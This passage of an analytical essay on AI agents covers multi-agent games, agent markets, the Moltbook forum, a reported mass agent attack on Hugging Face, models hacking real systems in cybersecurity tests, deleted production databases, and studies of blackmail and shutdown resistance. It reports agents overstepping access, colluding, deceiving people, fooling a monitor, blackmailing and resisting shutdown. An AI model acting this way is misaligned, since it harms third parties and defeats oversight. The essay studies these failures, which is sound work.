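Authority is less clear among agents. In an ordinary chat, the model takes instructions from the user and the operator. A message from another agent might pass on an order from the user, or it might be a colleague's suggestion, a stranger's request or an attack, and the model may not be able to tell which from the text alone.

### Cooperation over hundreds of rounds

Game theorists study cooperation with repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. In a single round, defecting always pays more. But if another round follows with probability δ, and a player who defects once faces defection ever after, the expected totals are

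cooperate: 3 / (1 − δ)

defect: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.99, cooperating is worth 300 points and defecting is worth 104. Players need some memory for this to work, since they can't respond to a defection they have forgotten.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether more memory helps agents. Two or three copies of the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds. The researchers prompted them to aim for long-run reward and told them that another round would very probably follow. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times with seven open-weight models.

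In several of the games, agents with no history mostly defected. A short history usually increased cooperation a lot, but longer ones reduced it in 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game. The table shows some of the results. In the public goods game, players gain if everyone pays into a common pot, but each can profit by holding back. In the trust game, one player must rely on another to return a favour.

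| Game and model | Cooperation with 2 past rounds visible | With 10 | With 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Public goods, Llama-4-Scout | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| Trust, Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Trust, Mistral-7B | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cooperation collapsed in some of the 18 pairings and declined slightly in others, such as Mistral-7B in the trust game. Where it collapsed, the agents failed at their own task, because both would have earned more by cooperating.

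The content of the history mattered more than its length. In the trust game, the researchers kept 80 rounds in view but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. Arike and colleagues similarly found that stock-trading agents strayed from their goal more because of their own past actions than because of padding. In a repeated game, each player's defections also become part of the other's context, so one defection can start a long series of retaliations. However, the invented records also gave the agents good reason to expect cooperation, so the recovery may partly have been a sensible response to that evidence.

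Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the game where it did so most for Llama-3.3-70B, the model, with 80 rounds visible, cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% when it reasoned first. But the kind of reasoning seems to matter. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, and its cooperation with 80 rounds visible rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. Since 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, the model may simply have learned to cooperate more, which a less cooperative opponent could exploit.

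None of the seven models was a frontier model, and every agent played against copies of itself. The study therefore shows that a long shared history can undermine cooperation, but not how often it does between current agents. Cooperation also isn't always good behaviour. Agents that cooperate to keep two shops' prices high would score well in such a game while harming the shops' customers.

### Markets

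In a market, an agent has to serve its own user while dealing politely with agents that serve someone else. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated one at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored a purchase as

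U = V × F − P

where V is the value to the customer of having the request met, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. They set V at twice the average price of the items requested. If a meal costs $10 on average, an agent that finds the right one for $8 earns its customer $12 of value, while one that pays $8 for the wrong meal loses $8.

When the agents received the three best matches for each request, some models came close to the highest possible total gains for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and their choices got worse with more search results. Going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

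All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A hurried human shopper might do the same, but human shoppers differ, so their mistakes partly cancel out. If most customers' agents share this bias, businesses have a strong reason to compete on speed instead of quality, even if no single purchase goes badly wrong.

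Agents have done better in real trading, at least among colleagues. In December 2025, for Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company gave each employee's Claude agent $100 to spend. The agents bargained in ordinary language without asking their users for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods, and they rated the deals as about fair.

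Anthropic also ran three parallel markets that didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of them, it randomly gave some people the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across the four markets, where the median price was $12, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Participants didn't seem to notice, and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A user with a weak agent may therefore keep losing money in negotiations without noticing.

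While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one of the agents said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. Pretraining contains many conversations between people arranging to meet, so an agent in an unfamiliar kind of exchange may fall back on a familiar one. The false excuse did no harm, and the outing went ahead. But the participants were volunteers who knew one another, and a market with fraudsters would be a much harder test.

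### Forums and shared chat rooms

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and some people claimed that its agents were forming a society. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Very little of this was conversation, since 93.5% of the comments got no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. Seven templates, some promoting cryptocurrency, made up 16% of all messages.

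Some of the most striking posts weren't evidence about agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) explains that people could post as agents, and that a researcher found several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed on the site.

Agents on a forum could still influence one another without conversing. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that they shifted towards the kinds of content that received upvotes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes, so a few popular posts could shape what many agents write. It also cites a finding that 18.4% of posts contained language urging some action. These figures don't show that agents carried out strangers' instructions, which would go well beyond writing in a popular style.

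*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small live experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and shared chat rooms. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

In one test, a researcher who owned neither agent told two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents were following instructions but had no reason to stop, and they continued for at least nine days, using only about 60,000 tokens. During the exchange, they began designing a system for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for.

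An earlier "endless" exchange between agents alarmed an owner, who shut one of them down. But a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Flux, one of the two agents in the nine-day exchange, had earlier mistaken its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began publicly posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. The other agent in the exchange identified the mistake but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux realized its error and ended the conversation.

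Unsafe rules also spread between agents. A researcher persuaded one agent to adopt a shared set of rules and later added harmful ones. The agent followed them and passed the rules on to another agent without being asked. But agents could make one another safer too. When a researcher made a suspicious request, one Claude agent warned another that it was being manipulated, and the two agreed on a policy for handling such requests. In a separate test, an agent refused more than a dozen variations of a request to produce harmful content or help spread malicious instructions to other agents.

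Shapira and colleagues present these as case studies, and people started most of the agents' actions. The cases show that agents can pass on both unsafe rules and caution to each other, but not which is more common. In many of the failures, an agent treated the wrong person as an authority, which a model can do without any other agents present.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts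 AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI learned about the breach only a week after it happened.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat when they found one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

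Contact did let the agents pool their discoveries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has three steps and that each agent has a 0.5% chance of solving any one of them. An agent working alone completes all three with probability 0.005³, or about one in 8 million, so even among 700 isolated agents the chance that anyone succeeds is about one in 11,000. If the 700 share every solution, the chance that the group completes all three is

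[1 − (1 − 0.005)^700]³ ≈ 91%

This overstates the benefit, because the calculation treats the copies' attempts as independent, and copies of a model tend to get stuck in the same places. But it shows how agents could become far more dangerous together without any one of them becoming more capable or less restrained. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

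The agents also did things for the group that didn't help with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that could ruin their chance of a passing score, because the results might help others. A few pressed agents that were nearly out of budget to volunteer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. But the group was disorderly, and agents sometimes interfered with one another's work or ignored requests to pause.

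In at least some cases, messages from other agents also made an agent less restrained. One agent recognised that a step would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, though the second had no more right than it did to approve the step. A model trained to defer to whoever is in charge may take a confident message as enough evidence that its sender is in charge.

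Of the 533 agents active in the channel while the attack was growing, over 90% joined in. That rate is a poor guide to how a typical agent would behave, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and those that found the channel were disproportionately ones that had been trying to cheat. Some agents that found the channel refused to take part, and others argued against particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. To measure peer influence more cleanly, researchers could replay the moments when agents hesitated, with and without the other agents' messages, and compare how often they went ahead.

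OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and system prompt. This is reassuring about ordinary products, but the finding comes from the company whose models caused the incident, and it may not apply to the many operators who build their own scaffolds.

### Were other agents absent from training?

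OpenAI trains agents to work in teams, so the incident is not a clear example of good behaviour failing in a new context. In some training tasks, a model can delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate with one another. But most of OpenAI's training and testing environments are meant to keep agents apart.

Unauthorised contact had also occurred in training. OpenAI found rare cases in which agents without any team tools found ways to collaborate, and the most severe forms became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. The company believes the behaviour began when agents learned in team training that working with other agents is useful, then applied this where they were supposed to work alone. Forms of cheating also increased during the same run and were rewarded, so some of what happened in July was probably reward hacking learned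 in training rather than a loss of good conduct in unfamiliar surroundings.

This is a reason to qualify the claim that the context is rare. These models were familiar with messages from other agents, but probably much less familiar with instructions from an agent that had a different task and no authority, at least in the training that teaches restraint. OpenAI concedes that its agents are not careful enough about whom they collaborate with, and says it is now building environments that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. As with tool use in the Claude 4 models, training had covered how to use a skill more thoroughly than when not to use it.

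The new environments also show that once a developer knows about a situation, it can extend training to cover it, which weakens the critics' second premise. OpenAI learned about this one through an attack on another company, although a team there had noticed some of the warning signs in late May. It will also be hard to train agents to trust each other the right amount, because an agent that distrusts every other agent would be a poor teammate and do badly in repeated games, while one that cooperates with anyone could join the next attack. Developers will need to train agents to tell whether a request comes from someone with the authority to make it, and scaffolds could help by labeling each message with its sender in a way other agents can't fake.

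## Real accounts, money and actions that cannot be undone

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from inside a test. Agents also act on real systems in ordinary work, when they change a company's database, email a customer or pay a bill. But they practice mostly on copies and stand-ins, where a mistake does no harm.

### What a sandbox leaves out

Agents fail often during reinforcement learning, and practice on real systems would be slow, expensive and harmful to people, so developers run the attempts in sandboxes. Each attempt has its own copy of the database. If one attempt out of 64 deletes its copy, the other 63 are unaffected, and the developer can start the next round with a fresh copy.

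If developers can reset everything in a training sandbox, no loss is permanent. The sandbox also contains no bystanders, and the money in its simulated bank accounts belongs to nobody. Developers can represent these harms only through scoring, for example by deducting points when an agent emails a stranger.

Suppose an agent is considering a shortcut that has a chance p of producing a benefit V and a chance q of causing a loss L. The shortcut is worth taking only if

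pV > qL

If a shortcut has a 60% chance of saving $100 of work and a 1% chance of destroying records worth $1 million, the expected saving is $60 and the expected loss is $10,000, so the agent should not take it. But if the grader checks only whether the agent finished the task, the loss counts as zero in training, and the shortcut is always worth taking there. Training on records of real use might not help much, since only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's API records appeared irreversible.

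### Mistaking the world for a simulation

Anthropic thinks its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of its training environments are simulations. It raises this possibility in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems.

Even a model that weighs evidence correctly could make this mistake. Suppose 99.9% of a model's training situations were simulated, so it starts with odds of 999 to 1 that any new situation is simulated too. It then sees something that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds fall to

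999 / 100 ≈ 10 to 1

which still puts the chance of a simulation at about 91%. For an agent working in a real company, that would be badly wrong.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation becomes dangerous when it also assumes that harmful actions are acceptable there. Anthropic found models reasoning this way in about 0.025% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos 5, mainly in tasks that involved operating a computer or website. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model correctly concluded that it was in a sandbox and used this to justify paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Auriel warns in *Auriel's RL Pet Peeves Mini-Series* that models that detect a simulation may also cheat, or make little effort because nothing signals that the work matters.

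A better-known worry is that models behave well only when they suspect a test. A model with that problem should behave worse when it says a scenario is real, whereas a model with the simulation habit should behave better. An obvious test would therefore make the first model look safer than it is when it knows its surroundings are real, and the second look more dangerous. One model could have both problems. For instance, it might behave well in a test of honesty but recklessly in a hacking exercise.

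### Four incidents on the real internet

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August the company found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic reports that this review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The search deliberately included many kinds of transcripts, and an agent with no route to the internet could not have caused such an incident, so four in 481 million isn't a useful failure rate.

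All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's products. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

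| Model | What it did | How it described its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside machines, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside organisation's system after its own target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until near the end | It recognised a real company and stopped |
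| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, it lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after accidentally cutting off its own target | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |

Anthropic identifies two faults in the models' conduct. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. The company had seen milder forms of both before, for example when Claude Fable 5 rationalized fixing prices in a simulated business. It found no sign that the models in the four incidents had goals beyond the exercise, hid evidence or worked with other agents.

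The simulation habit could explain at most two of the incidents. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. Both models seem to have assumed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Sandbox training could encourage that mistake too, since a sealed sandbox contains only what its builders put there.

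### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic investigated why the models acted as they did by restarting them from chosen points in the transcripts, often after editing the evidence in front of them, and counting what they did next. It calls this method resampling and has not yet used it on the early Opus 4.6.

The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its incident one at a time, without the rest of the context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion only three times, after about 1% of its actions.

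The copies had the same training, so a general habit of assuming that situations are simulated can't explain this gap on its own. Some of the gap is reasonable, since the copies hadn't been misled about internet access. But Mythos 5 had also committed to a plan that was acceptable only in a simulation. When the researchers paused the run shortly after that commitment and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged them in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never acknowledged them.

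Mythos 5's statements about its surroundings had little effect on its actions. When it was about to commit to the plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

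A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two models it studied closely. This resembles the stock-trading experiments, in which agents' past actions seemed to make them less likely to follow their instructions.

The research model's decision to stop turned out to be partly luck. In July, Anthropic had cautiously treated the decision as a sign that more advanced models respond better. But when the researchers reran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. If each ten-turn stretch had an independent 5.5% chance, the model would stop within 100 turns about 43% of the time, but it might never stop if its reasoning carries over from one stretch to the next.

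Instructions that let the research model end a broken task without penalty worked much better. In every rerun with those instructions, it ended the task within four turns of losing its target.

Permission strongly affected how often Opus 4.7 acted against the real company. It did so in 69% of unedited reruns and in 67% of reruns with added evidence that the company was real. When one of the company's systems displayed a notice forbidding access, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all of those actions only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Clearer evidence that the company was real would therefore have done little to protect it, because Opus 4.7 had already recognized this.

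### Newer models and the search for a cause

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. But models have not improved steadily. The finished version of Opus 4.6, which is older than all three, did so in 21% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%.

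These rates don't measure how often the models would harm real systems. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action, it had correctly said that the environment was simulated. The results are better evidence that models treat harm as more acceptable when they think it isn't real, which is dangerous if they can't reliably tell real systems from simulated ones.

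The recklessness also appeared outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data-engineering jobs that the models could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Anthropic found no single cause in training. Its classifiers flagged mild biased reasoning in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for recent models, but the rate did not rise during training, and it probably would have if training had consistently rewarded such reasoning. Some evidence also counts against a simple version of the simulation-habit hypothesis. In certain computer and website tasks late in training, Opus 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts as simulated more often than Mythos 5 did (about 0.21% of the time versus 0.14%), yet Opus 5 did much better in the replications.

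Broken training tasks may be another cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a spring 2026 review, the company flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems such as reward hacking and tasks that didn't work. An agent that often faces impossible tasks may learn to try anything. Anthropic had also prepared a few environments that rewarded a model for accepting failure, but left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake.

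*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an openly speculative essay, suggests that training could teach agents never to give up. When an agent gets stuck in a training environment, there may be no user to report back to, so admitting defeat never earns a reward. Developers can add tasks where the right answer is "I can't do this", such as a request to edit a missing file. But if the agent always finds the problem early in those tasks, it may learn that giving up after a long effort is never rewarded.

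The essay has no direct evidence about what companies' environments contain. The research model fits the idea fairly well, since it readily quit once it knew it could do so without penalty. The early Opus 4.6 fits less well. After it cut off its own target, it tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command didn't work.

### A test with the internet left on

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

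In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic did not find this form of concealment in its own four incidents. AISI found no real-world harm from the agent's actions.

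AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards to measure everything the models could do, so the results don't describe the products the public uses. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going out of scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

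This case does not depend on a false statement that there was no internet, so it strengthens the evidence that Mythos 5 was reckless. It is less useful for testing the simulation habit, because AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

### Two deleted databases

Agents have also destroyed real data in ordinary work. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the whole database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, according to a post by Lemkin quoted in SFist's *Local company's AI agent panics, deletes production data, then hallucinates a cover-up* (2025). Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that restoring the old version would not work. Lemkin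 recovered the data anyway.

The agent could do this because it had access to the production database, which holds live data, while working on software still in development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development from production and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

A similar accident happened on April 24, 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing changes. It ran into a problem with its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The volume held the company's live database and its backups. The agent had instructions not to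 run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

Several permissions together made this possible. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports what happened according to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of everything in the account. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, explains that Crane had created the token for routine work on web domains. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly did not. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

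### Whether access design is to blame

These details suggest a rival explanation, in which the fault lies with the people who set up the agents' access and not with training. We can write the expected damage from one kind of destructive action as

D = a × g × L

where a is the chance that the agent attempts it, g is the chance that its permissions let the attempt through, and L is the loss if it succeeds. A narrower token would have reduced g to zero at PocketOS, and a working undo would have made L small. Similarly, Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environment had been sealed as intended. Better access design would therefore have prevented most or all of the damage in these cases, whatever the agents' training.

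In July, Anthropic leaned towards this explanation and called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It had changed its mind by September, after a closer reading of the models' written reasoning, the resampling experiments and an analysis of the models' internal activity. Access can't explain why Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of replications and Sonnet 5 in 12%, since the simulated exercise gave both the same opportunities. The models differed in a, which developers can change through training. In one experiment, Anthropic continued training an intermediate version of Mythos 5 with more environments that teach limits. That version then averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

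Training's role in the database deletions is harder to judge, because no one has published reruns with other models and the same permissions. The PocketOS agent disobeyed an explicit instruction, so access was not the only problem. Abdelwahab thinks agents often don't understand the difference between production and staging. Training in sandboxes could plausibly contribute to this, since deleting a broken volume and starting again is often a sensible repair when the volume holds nothing important. But there is no evidence that the PocketOS agent thought it was in a simulation, and a hurried engineer with the same token might have made the same mistake.

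Some jobs also require dangerous permissions. An agent that pays invoices must be able to spend money, and a spending limit can reduce L but doesn't separate correct payments from wrong ones. An operator could add a second model to check each action, but biased reasoning can mislead the checker too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. An undo window works whether or not the agent and its monitor treat the data as real.

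## Agents that learn about their own oversight or replacement

An agent with access to a company's systems can read about the measures meant to control it and plans to switch it off. An agent that sorts email might find a thread about replacing it with a cheaper model. A coding agent might open the code that logs its own actions, and an agent doing market research might find a news story about its successor. When a developer announces that it will retire a model, customers have to update their software, and some may ask the retiring model to do it.

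At AI companies, agents can come across information about their own oversight or replacement as part of their work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) points out that models increasingly act as judges in the training, testing and monitoring of other models. The usage studies from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show how often agents outside AI companies come across such information.

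An agent may have had little post-training on how to respond to its own replacement, but its pretraining text includes many stories about computers that fight being switched off. Unlike an agent facing an unfamiliar error message, it has plenty of examples to follow, including many bad ones.

### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model acts against the organisation it works for, either to avoid being replaced or to achieve its goals. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, the model handled email at a fictional company and had the goal of promoting American industry. It then read that the company was adopting a global outlook and would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair.

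*Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that models also learned from the scenario that other decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. A run counted as blackmail only if a grading model classified it as an attempt and a program confirmed that the threat had gone to the right address. All 16 models blackmailed the executive in at least some runs.

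In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, reproduces Anthropic's charts, which give these rates over 100 runs per model:

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
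| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Some models cancelled the alert far less often, including Claude Sonnet 4 (22% of runs) and GPT-4.5 (7%). The researchers excluded models that often cancelled it in a control version that gave them no reason to let the executive die, so simple confusion about the alert is unlikely to explain the cancellations.

How often the models behaved harmfully depended on the scenario. In an earlier version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of runs, according to Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*. When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, harmful behaviour almost disappeared.

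Anthropic also told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. This comparison can't show that the belief caused the behaviour, because Anthropic grouped the runs by what the model wrote.

Lynch and colleagues later changed this belief more directly. They report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The 0% rate therefore probably depended partly on the model recognising the test, although it still avoided blackmail in about 93% of runs.

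Recognising tests may matter less for smaller models. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to treat facts in a marked part of the prompt as true. This training added little in preliminary safety audits because the small model they studied often already acted as if it believed the ordinary test prompts.

### Contrived scenarios and ordinary inboxes

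Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real deployments usually offer other options. It also put the important facts next to each other, which may have suggested that the model should use them all. The researchers called this a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the rule that a gun shown early in a play should go off later. When they published, they knew of no similar case in real use.

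In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. They argue that the blackmail scenario may have measured problem-solving instead of a wish to survive, because causing harm was the only way for a model to keep its goal.

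Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes the researchers' reply that agents often already receive specific objectives and access to large amounts of information on users' computers. Replacement plans and embarrassing secrets also appear in normal office data, though seldom together.

Invented numbers show how far this reply goes. Suppose an agent learns of its replacement in one run in 1,000, finds damaging information about the person responsible in one in 10,000, and has no acceptable alternative in one in 100. If these are independent, all three occur together in

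(1/1,000) × (1/10,000) × (1/100) = 1 in 1 billion

runs. A company with a billion runs a year would expect about one such case. The true chance could be much higher, since an agent that reads one person's whole inbox may find both the plan and the secret there. But the calculation also shows that a 96% blackmail rate in the full scenario says little about how often blackmail would happen in practice.

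Less dramatic harms can occur with fewer coincidences. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib who had rejected its code. They say the agent was trying to make the maintainer reverse the decision. No one had threatened to shut the agent down, so the case is evidence that agents can use coercion in real life, but not that they do so to avoid being shut down.

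### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research ran a simpler test, without the affair or the executive. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The study covered more than 100,000 trials.

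*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

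Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user. This is awkward for operators of long-running agents, because in Chen's experiments rules survived compaction when they were in the system prompt.

Thorstad thinks these results provide little support for the fear that people could not shut down an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe. The models were tested only on maths problems, which involved no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from the results. However, operators don't always write clear instructions, and an agent that keeps working after an ambiguous shutdown order could still do damage.

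Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test and concluded that the model was mistakenly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. According to Thorstad, the three models tested also stopped resisting when the prompt explained that the operator would wipe them and install a more capable system. A strong wish to survive should have made them resist more after that explanation.

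But *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade found more resistance to shutdown when it told models they would never run again. This may be because, unlike models told that a better system was taking over, these models were given no reason to accept the shutdown.

### Acting for other models

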